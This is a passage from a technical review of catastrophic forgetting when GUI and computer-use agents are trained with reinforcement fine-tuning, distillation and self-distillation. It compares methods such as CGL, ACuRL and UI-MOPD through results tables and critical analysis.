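For Qwen2.5-VL-3B in the first training order, the ablation gives these final scores:

| Method | Steps correct | Whole recordings correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 81.53% | 36.78% |
| GRPO with SFT on every prompt | 81.68% | 36.79% |
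| GRPO with SFT on failed prompts | 81.90% | 37.12% |
| Failed prompts and entropy weight | 82.23% | 37.62% |
| Failed prompts and gradient projection | 82.10% | 37.57% |
| Full CGL | 82.33% | 38.03% |
| SFT on all categories at once | 83.48% | 41.66% |

CGL's forgetting measure is −0.02 in one order, compared with −0.62 for GRPO, and +0.13 and −0.06 in the other two. The full method also scores higher than GRPO on both accuracy measures in every order, so the improvement is small but consistent.

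Most of the improvement in retention seems to come from the projection. With SFT on failed prompts and the projection, the forgetting measure is already −0.05 before the entropy weight is added. The evidence for the entropy weight is weaker. Fixed weights of 1, 0.2 and 0.01 gave step accuracies of 81.62%, 81.58% and 81.90%, compared with 82.33% for the changing weight. These differences are small for results without repeated runs.

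In the table's second row, adding SFT to every prompt didn't increase forgetting (−0.57, compared with GRPO's −0.62). Forgetting was roughly ten times as great with SFT alone, but the learning rate was also ten times as high. This suggests that the SFT loss doesn't necessarily cause severe forgetting when the steps are small, although GRPO's gradient and KL penalty may also have protected the model.

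CGL's average change in step accuracy is close to zero partly because a gain of 1.75 points on system tools offsets losses in other categories. According to the supplement to *CGL*, step accuracy on communication apps fell from 84.23% just after the agent trained on them to 81.99% at the end of training. This loss of 2.24 points is more than twice GRPO's largest loss, and CGL ends 1.44 points behind GRPO on these apps.

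CGL also has only a small advantage over GRPO in learning new categories. It averages 82.8% when tested just after each of the six later stages, compared with 82.5% for GRPO and 82.8% for SFT. *CGL* says that GRPO adapts more slowly, and its preliminary runs with the 0.5-billion-parameter model support this, but by the end of each stage the 3B model trained with GRPO is almost as accurate as those trained with the other two methods.

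CGL also gets more steps right than GRPO at other model sizes. With 0.5 billion parameters, the model gets 77.84% of steps right under CGL and 76.57% under GRPO, and CGL's forgetting measure is −0.52. With 7 billion, it gets 83.85% right under CGL and 83.17% under GRPO, and CGL's forgetting measure is −0.03. The 7-billion-parameter model also gets every step right in 42.8% of recordings under CGL, compared with 40.4% under GRPO.

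Training with GRPO on all seven categories at once gives a step accuracy of 82.41%, almost the same as CGL's 82.33%. *CGL* presents this as evidence that learning in stages can match joint training. But CGL also uses demonstrations, so joint SFT is also a relevant comparison. Joint SFT beats CGL by 1.15 points on steps and 3.6 points on whole recordings. So even with almost no forgetting, the agent learns less than it could have from all the data together.

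### What each repair requires

GUI-AiF adds the least overhead of the three to an existing RFT run. It needs no extra labels or rollouts, and calculating the spread of four boxes takes almost no time. But it depends on varied guesses on current screens helping on future ones. Its bonuses also apply only when the agent predicts a position, so they don't help it choose what to type or decide that a task is finished.

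GUI-AC also adds little computation, but a developer has to choose three more settings and needs a reward with a meaningful threshold for success. It suits cases where the agent sometimes gets the new screen right. CGL can help earlier, when the agent is still always wrong, provided someone has supplied the correct action.

Grounding datasets already contain the true box, because the reward depends on it, so CGL needs no extra labels for grounding. However, it must calculate and compare two gradients. For a 3-billion-parameter model, storing one extra gradient at 16-bit precision takes about 6 gigabytes, before it is split across chips. That is manageable in training, but it is much more overhead than GUI-AiF's bonus adds.

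No direct comparison shows which method a developer should prefer. GUI-AiF and GUI-AC train on changing devices and test single predictions, while CGL trains on changing phone apps and tests several kinds of action. In principle, CGL and GUI-AC could work together. CGL's SFT would introduce an action the agent never samples, and GUI-AC's wider margin would help that action become common.

When a screen is redesigned, that combination would still not protect the agent's behavior on the old version. CGL uses SFT when the model gives the right answer a very low probability, which is also when SFT changes the model's current behavior most. That behavior is still correct for any users who still have the old layout, and a developer would need to include old screens in training or testing to know whether the agent had kept it.

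## Reinforcement learning in live software

GUI-AiF, GUI-AC and CGL train agents on stored screens, where a wrong click doesn't affect what the agent sees next. In live software the agent has to finish whole tasks, and its success rate can fall either because the software has changed or because training has overwritten something the agent could do before. Only the second is forgetting, though both would look much the same to a user.

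### When only the software changes

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, measured the first problem by running agents on the same tasks, without further training, on the latest version of the LibreOffice office suite, on an old version with a very different interface, on Windows instead of Ubuntu, and at a lower screen resolution. Success rates fell by up to 51%.

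That figure is relative, and the starting scores were low. On the spreadsheet program Calc, which Xue and colleagues use for their later work on these changes, the two agents they study start at 6.5% and 15.3%, so losing half means a drop of about 3 or 8 points. The recovery figure is also relative. Three rounds of training on the changed software raised success by up to 145%, but a rise from 3.2% to 7.8% would be an increase of that size.

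In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) isolated the effect of website redesigns. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces that imitate different eras of web design, and kept the tasks and content fixed. Some old versions put the search box at the bottom of the page, and some modern ones show pop-up advertisements. Agents that work from screenshots were vulnerable to these changes, and those that read the page's underlying text became brittle after fine-tuning on a single version.

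Their remedy was supervised training. A stronger agent carried out the tasks on all six versions, guided by plans that people had checked on only one, and smaller models learned to imitate it. This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 20.4% to 37.7%. Training on all the versions together avoids forgetting earlier ones, but the old versions must still be available.

A developer needs to run the retrained agent on both the old and new software to tell the two problems apart after an update. Xue and colleagues discuss how well their retrained agents handle the changed versions of Calc, but not whether they still handle the original. Their evidence on forgetting comes from moving agents between applications.

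### How ACuRL trains an agent

Xue and colleagues' method, ACuRL, needs no human demonstrations. The agent first explores an application freely. It also looks through documents, slides or emails collected from the web, without editing them, so that the training tasks can refer to realistic content. GPT-5 then uses the records of both to write 256 tasks for each training round. People judged 94% of a sample of 144 tasks to be valid.

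The difficulty of the tasks depends on the agent's results. After each round, the agent attempts every task eight times. If it succeeds more than 70% of the time, GPT-5 replaces the task with a harder one. If it succeeds less than 30% of the time, GPT-5 writes an easier task for practising one of the skills involved. For success rates in between, GPT-5 varies the setting but keeps the difficulty about the same.

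This makes it less likely that all the rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, which would give GRPO no learning signal. The easier tasks therefore address the same problem as CGL's supplied answers, but don't require anyone to know the right action.

An automatic judge, CUAJudge, decides whether each attempt succeeded. It lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, compares the software's state before and after, and looks for evidence that the agent met each requirement. Its verdicts matched human judgments on 93.7% of 288 attempts. About one in 18 of the attempts it passed had actually failed, so the reward is slightly noisy.

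The agent gets a reward of 1 or 0 for the whole attempt, and GRPO gives every action in that attempt the same advantage. A correct click in a failed attempt therefore becomes less likely in that update. Over many attempts these errors should mostly average out, because useful clicks appear more often in successful attempts. However, a single reward for the whole attempt is a much rougher signal for grounding than a reward for each click.

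The published objective includes a KL penalty, but Xue and colleagues say in an appendix that they removed it for the experiments. Clipping probably had little effect too, because they describe the training as strictly on-policy, which normally means one update per batch of rollouts. The main limits on the agent's drift were the use of its own rollouts for training and a low learning rate of $10^{-6}$.

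ACuRL's runs lasted 225 steps without the collapse that *CGL* reports for GRPO without a KL penalty. They are therefore useful evidence about RFT without that penalty on whole tasks. But Xue and colleagues don't compare them with a run that kept the penalty, or measure how much forgetting SFT would have caused.

### Training on one application

Xue and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B separately on six applications. Impress, Calc and Writer are LibreOffice's programs for slides, spreadsheets and documents. Thunderbird is an email client, KAlgebra is a mathematics program and Celestia simulates the night sky. They tested each trained agent on all six, three times over. These are the changes from the base model after three rounds, in percentage points:

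| Trained on | Test tasks | UI-TARS, same application | UI-TARS, worst change elsewhere | Qwen3-VL, same application | Qwen3-VL, worst change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impress | 107 | +9.6 | −0.6 (Calc) | +12.2 | −1.3 (Calc) |
| Calc | 107 | +2.5 | −4.1 (Celestia) | +8.9 | +1.0 (Celestia) |
| Writer | 83 | +6.8 | −0.3 (Impress) | +11.2 | +0.7 (Impress) |
| Thunderbird | 15 | +22.3 | −2.0 (Writer) | +28.9 | −3.5 (Calc) |
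| KAlgebra | 31 | +17.2 | −3.0 (Celestia) | +17.2 | −2.0 (Celestia) |
| Celestia | 33 | +7.0 | +1.0 (Calc) | +8.1 | −3.1 (Calc) |

The agents improved by 3 to 29 points on the application they trained on. Of the 60 scores on other applications, 46 rose, one stayed the same and 13 fell, none by more than 4.1 points. This supports the claim that training on one application doesn't badly damage performance on others.

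Some of the numbers rest on very few tasks. The 29-point gain comes from Thunderbird, where the agent solved 12 of 15 tasks instead of an average of 7.7. The largest loss, on Celestia, is four attempts out of 99. The reported standard deviations don't establish how reliable such changes are, because they come from testing the same trained agent three times, and retraining with another random seed could produce larger differences.

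All ten agents trained on other applications also improved on Thunderbird, by 2 to 18 points. They may have learned general habits, such as avoiding repeated actions. But for each model, all five comparisons use the same base score, so a base score that was low by chance would inflate all five gains.

The Qwen agent trained on Thunderbird shows the clearest sign of a loss. Its score on Calc fell from 15.3% to 9.4% after two rounds, then partly recovered to 11.8%. Calc has 107 tasks, and its scores usually varied by only one or two points between tests, so chance is a less convincing explanation for this drop. Even so, a few of 60 comparisons would show a drop by chance.

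### Training on several applications in turn

A base model that was never very good at an application has little to lose there. The skills an agent has just learned are a harder test, and Xue and colleagues also trained agents on up to five applications in sequence. The longest sequence used Qwen3-VL-8B, with these success rates in percent:

| After training on | Impress | KAlgebra | Calc | Celestia | Writer |
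|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 27.0 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 18.9 |
| Impress | 39.2 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 11.1 | 24.9 |
| KAlgebra | 35.8 | 20.5 | 15.9 | 11.1 | 19.7 |
| Calc | 35.4 | 22.6 | 19.7 | 14.2 | 18.1 |
| Celestia | 33.9 | 25.8 | 19.3 | 16.2 | 22.5 |
| Writer | 37.3 | 24.7 | 18.7 | 17.2 | 25.7 |

By the end, the forgetting measure is about +0.6 points, so the earlier skills improved slightly on average. But the agent's score on Impress fell by 5.3 points over three stages, which is 43% of what it had gained there. The agent recovered most of that loss in the last stage, when it trained on Writer. Writer and Impress belong to the same office suite and share many menus, so this stage may have worked as accidental replay.

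UI-TARS did worse in a shorter sequence. Its score on Impress rose from 31.1% to 40.7%, then fell to 36.7% after training on KAlgebra and 33.9% after Calc, a loss of 71% of the gain. Its KAlgebra score also fell by 2.2 points after the Calc stage, and together the two falls give a forgetting measure of −4.5. Impress has enough tasks for a 6.8-point fall to stand out from the testing noise, although both figures come from a single training run.

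Xue and colleagues conclude that the method avoids catastrophic forgetting because the overall score keeps rising. For UI-TARS, the overall score rose in the final stage even though the score on Calc, the application used for training in that stage, went from 6.8% to 6.6%. Thunderbird and Celestia, which weren't part of the training sequence, each rose by about four points. The overall score weights all six applications equally, so Thunderbird's 15 tasks count as much as the 107 for Impress.

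Neither final agent scored below its base model on any of the six applications. The claim therefore holds if forgetting means losing what the base model could do, but it is too strong for UI-TARS if forgetting also includes losing what the agent learned during the stream.

The Qwen agent also ended below the specialists, scoring an average of 3.0 points less on the five applications in its sequence than agents trained on each one alone. The largest gap was on Calc, where it scored 18.7% and the specialist scored 24.2%. Most of that gap was present when the Calc stage finished, so the agent had learned less by then. Later stages may have been shorter, but Xue and colleagues don't give their length.

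These scores can't measure how much grounding the agents kept. Xue and colleagues attributed 37% of the failures of the agent trained on five applications to missing knowledge or poor planning, 30% to stopping too early, and only 12% to grounding errors. Better planning could hide a small loss of grounding, and a fall in whole-task success may be unrelated to the agent's ability to find buttons.

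New tasks in each round may also have helped. When Xue and colleagues kept training UI-TARS on the first round's tasks, its score on Impress fell from 34.2% to 32.6% over the next two rounds, whereas it rose to 40.7% with new tasks. The agent overfit to the fixed set of tasks even though it was learning from its own rollouts.

### Do sparse weight updates explain retention?

Xue and colleagues suggest that the agents kept their skills because training changed few of their weights. About 80% of the weights moved by $10^{-5}$ or less, which the researchers count as unchanged.

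In the language part of the model, the first one or two layers changed least, and the layers above them changed by roughly equal amounts. In the part that processes images, the first layer changed most and deeper layers changed progressively less. Xue and colleagues think the agent had to adapt its low-level vision to new applications but didn't need to adapt its early processing of text.

The idea comes from Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They compared published language models before and after RL and found that RL had typically changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, compared with 85% to 94% for SFT. When they trained only the weights that RL would have changed, they got almost the same model, with equal or better test scores.

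The KL penalty had little effect on how many weights changed. In one comparison, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8% without it. The training data mattered much more. SFT on correct answers sampled from the model left about 91% of the weights unchanged. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, changed more than 90% of them when the answers were unlike the model's own. Sparsity could therefore be another result of training on familiar answers, rather than a separate reason RFT forgets less.

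It could also be largely an effect of how computers store numbers. Models usually run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. To change the stored value of a weight $w$, an update has to be larger than roughly

$$|\Delta w|\approx\frac{|w|}{256}$$

A weight of 0.02 must move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes. Adam, the usual optimiser, moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each training step. The weight would therefore need about 78 steps in the same direction at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and about eight at $10^{-5}$, the rate *CGL* used for SFT.

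*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) confirmed this for GRPO. About 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% had the same BF16 value afterwards. The training software kept a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which the small changes could build up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) finds that updates to a 30-billion-parameter model look sparse in BF16 but much less so at 32 bits.

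Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their own RL training entirely in 32-bit numbers. The sparsity disappeared, and the models performed just as well. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that RFT works because it leaves most weights untouched.

The threshold of $10^{-5}$ adds to the problem, because at ACuRL's learning rate a weight needs about ten steps in one direction to cross it. Mukherjee and colleagues found that in one model trained with PPO, 81% of the weights counted as unchanged at that threshold, but only 52% at a threshold a thousand times smaller. In a model trained with GRPO, the share barely changed. Xue and colleagues report results for only one threshold, so the true share of changed weights in their agents could be well above 20%.

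Precision may not fully explain the sparsity. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted changes in a way that allows for BF16 rounding and found that RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left at most 19%. A higher learning rate removed most of the sparsity, but they argue that rounding alone can't produce it, because the optimiser's 32-bit records would let consistent small changes accumulate.

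Zhu and colleagues also found that five RL runs from the same model tended to change the same weights, even with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the overlap was about 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the pretrained model. Rounding could also contribute, since all five runs started with the same small weights, and small weights are the easiest to change in BF16.

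Their more promising finding is that SFT rotated the leading directions of the weight matrices more than RL did. Jin and colleagues had restored some of a Llama model's lost ability by resetting such directions, so a few changes to these directions may do more harm than many small changes elsewhere, a difference that counting changed weights would miss.

### Protecting selected neurons

Shang and colleagues act on that possibility in their eight-application OSWorld stream, where an agent trained with ordinary RL had lost almost 16 points on VLC before partly recovering. Their method selects which neurons training on each new application may change in the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately.

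After each stage, the method adds the 2% of neurons that were most active to a protected set. During the next stage, it treats a protected neuron in one of two ways. If the neuron is not among the most active on the current data, the method sets its gradient to zero, on the assumption that it holds a skill specific to an older application. If it is among the most active, the method lets it change, but removes the part of the gradient $g$ that lies along directions in which earlier training moved it:

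$$\tilde g=g-UU^{\top}g$$

The columns of $U$ are up to four such directions. If earlier training moved a neuron along $(1,0)$ and the new gradient is $(3,2)$, the neuron receives only $(0,2)$. All other neurons train as usual.

This projection carries information forward from earlier applications without storing their screenshots, whereas CGL's uses only gradients from the current stage. Shang and colleagues report that this projection reduces the losses on earlier applications while the agent keeps learning new ones.

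The protection is still indirect. To a first approximation, a step leaves an old skill unharmed if it is at right angles to the gradient of the old task's loss, but the method uses the direction of earlier weight changes instead of calculating that gradient. The two can differ, especially for skills the base model already had, because training may never have needed to change the weights those skills depend on. The method also leaves the attention layers free to change, and even by the eighth application it protects at most 14% of the MLP neurons.

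## Using specialist teachers as the reference

The KL penalties described so far pull an agent toward an earlier version of itself, which can preserve a skill but can't add one. If the reference is a model that is better at the new task, the agent also learns from the same penalty.

### On-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores every token in them. The score of token $y_t$ is

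$$s_t=\ln\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ the student. The score is positive if the teacher was more likely than the student to write that token at that point. Training makes tokens with positive scores more probable and the others less probable, which on average reduces KL(student ‖ teacher).

After the settings icon moves to the other side of the screen, the student still clicks the old position 95% of the time, while the teacher clicks the new one 95% of the time. If four rollouts all click the old position, GRPO's advantages are all zero. The teacher still gives each of those clicks a score of ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94, so the student learns to avoid the old position before it has found the new one.

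A penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the student is zero at the start of a stage, when the two models are identical, and resists changes after that. The distance to a teacher, by contrast, is large at the start and shrinks as the student learns.

SFT on the teacher's answers would also teach the new position, but it trains the student on text the student might never write. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) compares SFT with on-policy distillation on agent tasks, using a 1.7-billion-parameter student. With 8-billion-parameter specialists as teachers, SFT recovered 99.3% of their performance and distillation recovered 73.3%. But the student lost 14.8 points on other tasks with SFT, compared with 3.3 with distillation. With teachers of the student's own size, both methods recovered more than 96%, and the student still lost more on other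 tasks with SFT (5.4 points versus 2.1).

Distillation can also cause forgetting, because the student moves toward the teacher wherever the two differ. In the mathematics experiments of *OPDArena* (2026), students forgot more when the teacher was larger or came from SFT, and less when the teacher was an RL-trained version of the student. But a student doesn't necessarily inherit all of its teacher's losses. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, excessive SFT had lowered a teacher's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 43.6% to 36.4%, but a student that learned from this teacher using the student's own answers scored 43.0%.

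### Separate teachers for desktops and phones

*UI-MOPD* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy distillation to an agent that works on both desktops and phones. The two platforms have conflicting conventions. For example, going back may mean closing a window on a computer but pressing the back button on a phone. If, on the same phone screen, the mobile specialist would press the button with probability 0.9 and the desktop specialist with probability 0.1, a student that had to match both equally would press it half the time. UI-MOPD avoids this by sending each rollout only to the specialist for its platform.

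Lian and colleagues first trained the two specialists from copies of Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking with SFT, one on about 108,000 recorded desktop steps and the other on about 52,000 mobile steps. They then trained the student, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on a mix of prompts from both platforms, with eight rollouts per prompt.

A rule compares each action with the recorded one. The reward is 1 if every required part matches, such as the type of action and a position inside the right element, −0.5 if the action is valid but wrong, and −1 if the software can't interpret the output. A click just outside the button therefore gets the same reward as a completely wrong action. The advantage is the reward minus the group's average, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

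The objective subtracts a KL penalty, estimated with k3 and weighted by 0.01, that pulls the student toward the platform's specialist. The penalty applies only while the group's average reward is at or below a threshold. If the threshold were zero, a group with three correct answers and five valid but wrong ones would average 0.06, which would switch the penalty off. Lian and colleagues argue that imitating the specialist may restrict further improvement once the student is succeeding.

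With such a small weight, the reward largely determines the update when a group contains both right and wrong actions. The specialist matters most when all eight rollouts earn the same low reward, because only the KL term then affects the update. Ordinary GRPO would then pull the student back toward its old behaviour, whereas UI-MOPD pulls it toward a model that may produce the right action. CGL's supplied answers address the same problem. Among cases where student and teacher disagreed, Lian and colleagues found that the teacher's useful corrections were concentrated in low-reward groups.

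The training is only partly on-policy. The student generates its own text, but because the reward compares its action with a recorded one, it apparently trains on single steps from stored screens, without encountering the screens that its own mistakes would lead to.

### Results on desktops and phones

Lian and colleagues tested whole tasks on OSWorld and on MobileWorld, a benchmark with 117 phone tasks. All the models in this table have 8 billion parameters:

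| Training | OSWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 33.9% | 7.7% |
| SFT on desktop data only | 35.8% | 0% |
| SFT on mobile data only | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| SFT on both | 35.0% | 6.4% |
| Merging by averaging weights | 36.5% | 6.8% |
| TIES merging | 36.8% | 0% |
| RL on both, no teacher | 35.9% | 9.4% |
| Desktop teacher only | 36.0% | 7.7% |
| Mobile teacher only | 34.9% | 10.3% |
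| One teacher trained on both platforms | 35.9% | 8.7% |
| UI-MOPD, teacher chosen at random | 36.4% | 9.4% |
| UI-MOPD, penalty always on | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| UI-MOPD | 38.2% | 12.0% |

TIES merging combines the weight changes of several models after discarding small changes and resolving those that point in opposite directions.

UI-MOPD gains 4.3 points on each benchmark and has the best OSWorld score in the table. Choosing the teacher at random removes about 40% of the gain on OSWorld and 60% of the gain on MobileWorld, which supports matching specialists to platforms. But the MobileWorld results come from very few tasks. UI-MOPD's score of 12.0% is about 14 successes, compared with nine for the base model and 11 for RL without a teacher. The standard error of that score is about three points, so the ranking of the closest methods is uncertain.

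SFT on mobile data alone is a stronger competitor to UI-MOPD than the paper's discussion suggests. Lian and colleagues combine the desktop and mobile scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance, and mobile-only SFT scores 18.9% to UI-MOPD's 18.3%. Mobile-only SFT didn't damage desktop performance, whereas desktop-only SFT reduced mobile success to zero.

That 0% score may be due more to the wrong command format than to a loss of grounding. The two platforms use different commands, so an agent that issues desktop commands on a phone would fail every task. The TIES-merged model also scored 0% on MobileWorld, but on stored Android screens it found the right element 86.0% of the time, compared with 88.0% for the base model.

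Conflicting conventions also seem to matter less for larger models. A 32-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on both platforms scored 44.4% on OSWorld and 16.2% on MobileWorld, close to the separate specialists' 46.3% and 16.2%. A developer who can afford to run a model of that size may not need to distil two specialists into a smaller one.

Lian and colleagues generated training tasks from the same software environments that the benchmarks use. The scores may therefore overstate how well UI-MOPD would work on unfamiliar software.

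### General grounding

They also tested the models on stored screens. AndroidControl\* is their selection of 4,260 steps from recorded Android tasks, scored on the whole action, and the other three benchmarks test grounding:

| Training | AndroidControl\* | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot V2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 78.7% | 43.7% | 91.3% | 52.1% |
| SFT on both | 75.9% | 39.9% | 89.4% | 48.8% |
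| TIES merging | 74.0% | 37.1% | 88.6% | 47.2% |
| RL on both, no teacher | 78.1% | 42.6% | 90.7% | 51.2% |
| One teacher trained on both platforms | 78.6% | 42.9% | 90.9% | 51.8% |
| UI-MOPD | 80.1% | 43.1% | 90.9% | 52.8% |

SFT on data from both platforms lost between 1.8 and 3.8 points on these tests. UI-MOPD stayed within 0.6 points of the base model or improved on it. However, RL without a teacher also lost little, at most 1.1 points, so the specialist teachers can explain only a small part of the retention.

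Some changes don't show up in the averages. UI-MOPD's accuracy on ScreenSpot V2 rose from 90.1% to 92.2% for desktop screens but fell from 93.4% to 91.6% for phone screens. Its score also fell from 24.1% to 18.5% on the part of OSWorld-G that tests whether a model refuses impossible requests.

### When specialists arrive one after another

UI-MOPD trains its student on both desktop and mobile prompts throughout. The experiment therefore shows how to combine two specialists, but provides only indirect evidence about continual fine-tuning when the old data are no longer available.

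In the runs closest to a continual fine-tuning stream, Lian and colleagues trained the agent with RL on one platform and then the other. The agent scored 36.6% on OSWorld and 9.4% on MobileWorld when trained on phones first, and 33.7% and 11.1% when trained on desktops first. Neither order left it more than 0.2 points below the base model on either benchmark. But they don't report scores between stages, so the agent may have lost some of what it learned in the first stage.

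Qiu (2026), in *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, tested a real stream, though with a text model of 1.5 billion parameters. Specialists in logic, mathematics, code, safety and instruction following taught the student one after another. The base student averaged 35.7% on 14 benchmarks, and the final averages were:

| Method | Kept from earlier stages | Average |
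|---|---|---|
| Distillation in sequence | nothing beyond the current student | 42.9% |
| Replay, seven steps in all per stage | previous student, old prompts | 46.7% |
| Replay, seven steps per earlier domain | previous student, old prompts | 49.0% |
| Recovery stage at the end | the model from every stage, old prompts | 48.6% |
| All specialists at once | every specialist and all prompts | 49.0% |

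Learning from its own answers didn't protect the student from forgetting. In the safety stage, its average on the logic, mathematics and code benchmarks fell from 49.1% to 39.5%. It recovered to 45.5% in the next stage, which contained none of those subjects, so some of the fall may have come from a change in how the student presented its answers.

Replay closed almost the whole gap between training in stages and training with all the specialists at once. The student answered old prompts again, and a frozen copy from the previous stage scored the answers. For an agent, this would mean applying the KL penalty to old screenshots as well as new ones. But the frozen copy can preserve only the skills it still has, so small losses could accumulate over many stages. The better version of replay also needs more steps as domains are added, and the total would grow from 70 for five domains to 315 for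 ten.

Merging did much better here than in UI-MOPD. TIES merging of the five specialists averaged 52.3%, higher than any of the trained students. Qiu points out that the five specialists all came from the student itself and had changed its weights by at most 0.5% of their overall size, which makes merging easier.

Developers of large models already use recovery stages of this kind. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a final round of distillation from the checkpoints of earlier stages, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a similar round between RL stages to restore skills that had weakened.

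### A model as its own teacher

Training a specialist for every new interface takes a lot of compute. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model as its own teacher. This is the SDFT method that Joshi and colleagues compared with carefully tuned SFT. The teacher sees the prompt and a demonstration of a correct answer, while the student sees only the prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves the student's token probabilities toward the teacher's.

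The method relies on the model's ability to learn from a demonstration in its prompt. On a tool-calling task, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of the problems without the demonstration and 100% with it. With the demonstration, its answers also diverged less from the base model than those of a model trained with SFT (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26 nats).

The researchers trained the model separately on three tasks and tested six earlier abilities, on which the base model averaged 65.5%:

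| New task | Base: new task | SFT: new task | SFT: earlier abilities | SDFT: new task | SDFT: earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 32.1% | 66.2% | 53.4% | 70.2% | 64.5% |
| Tool use | 42.9% | 63.2% | 56.0% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | 30.1% | 35.5% | 60.2% | 40.2% | 65.4% |

SDFT learned more and forgot less than SFT on all three tasks. When one model learned the tasks in sequence, it largely kept each skill with SDFT, but with SFT its score on each task fell once training moved to the next.

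Part of SFT's disadvantage arises because the researchers chose its settings based only on performance on the new task. SFT can forget far less when it is tuned for retention, as it was in experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes roughly four times as long. It also needs a capable model. On the science task, SDFT taught a 3-billion-parameter model less than SFT did, but it beat SFT by four points with 7 billion parameters and by seven points with 14 billion. The small models in most of the forgetting experiments on computer-use agents might therefore be poor teachers for themselves.

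*Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) extends self-distillation for computer-use agents from grounding to multi-step phone tasks and reports higher success rates than earlier methods. The self-teachers often failed to follow the extra information they were given, so the method first trains the agent to use it better. Higher success on new tasks doesn't establish that the agent kept its old skills.

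### Forgetting under self-distillation

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, dispute that self-distillation is generally safe for continual learning. They tested SDPO, a related method whose teacher sees a solution or feedback, by training on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. With a frozen teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 56.4% in mathematics after the first stage, compared with 44.7% under GRPO. By the end, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% for the base model. With a teacher that followed the student more quickly, the model collapsed in the third stage. The model trained with GRPO, without a KL penalty, finished above the base model in every category.

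Wang and colleagues explain this with a theorem about excess drift. In the earlier example, the base model picks three buttons with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first two are correct. A teacher that has seen a demonstration with the second button might pick them with probabilities 0.18, 0.80 and 0.02, which gives it a KL divergence of 0.55 nats from the base model. The policy closest to the base model with the same success rate keeps the base model's preference for the first button and has a divergence of 0.15 nats. The teacher therefore pulls the student toward one particular solution, even though the student writes its own answers.

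The comparison is weakened by the learning rates, which were $10^{-5}$ for SDPO and $10^{-6}$ for GRPO. *CGL* has the same tenfold difference, but here the method at a disadvantage learns from its own answers. The experiment shows that training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee retention, but not how much of the forgetting came from the teacher and how much from larger update steps.

In *iSDFT*, Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried to make SDFT safer by limiting the teacher's influence early in training and adding a small KL penalty toward the frozen base model. After training on one new task with their method, scores fell by no more than half a point on 73% of their tests of general ability, compared with 52% for the best competing method. In a separate comparison, adding the penalty improved 26 of 32 retention scores but did not improve learning of the new task.

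The benefit didn't extend to a skill learned during the stream. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned tool use and then science, its tool-use score fell by 2.0 points during the science stage, almost the same as the 2.1-point drop with ordinary SDFT. The penalty probably couldn't help because the base model never had the improved skill.

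## Cases in which reinforcement fine-tuning still forgets

GRPO can also forget when it learns only from a reward, with no teacher. On the resolution stream, it only matched SFT by the end, and GUI-AiF lost accuracy on phone text when phones came last in the training order. Models lose more when they learn new object categories or are trained on something very narrow.

### Learning new kinds of object

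Lou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2-VL models on streams of images and videos. In a class-incremental stream, each stage introduces new classes of object. One such stream splits the 200 classes of ImageNet-R into ten stages of 20, with five labelled images per class. In a domain-incremental stream, the classes stay the same but the style changes, for example from photographs to clip art.

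Each cell below gives final accuracy, then forgetting, in percentage points. Forgetting is the average drop from the best score on each earlier stage, so here a positive number is a loss. For the two detection streams, accuracy means average precision, which also depends on how well the boxes fit. RaPO is the researchers' own method.

| Stream | Stages | SFT | GRPO | RaPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R, new classes | 10 | 64.5 / 39.8 | 74.7 / 20.0 | 85.9 / 4.7 |
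| CUB-200, new bird species | 10 | 19.1 / 71.3 | 28.7 / 45.5 | 45.2 / 19.1 |
| Kinetics-200, new actions in videos | 10 | 33.9 / 61.5 | 50.7 / 34.7 | 54.9 / 27.3 |
| COCO, detecting new objects | 5 | 7.1 / 13.4 | 14.6 / 6.7 | 19.3 / 1.4 |
| DomainNet, new styles | 6 | 63.1 / 1.3 | 64.5 / 0.3 | 66.3 / 0.2 |
| Pascal, detection in new styles | 4 | 34.6 / 0.6 | 34.6 / 1.2 | 37.2 / 0.8 |

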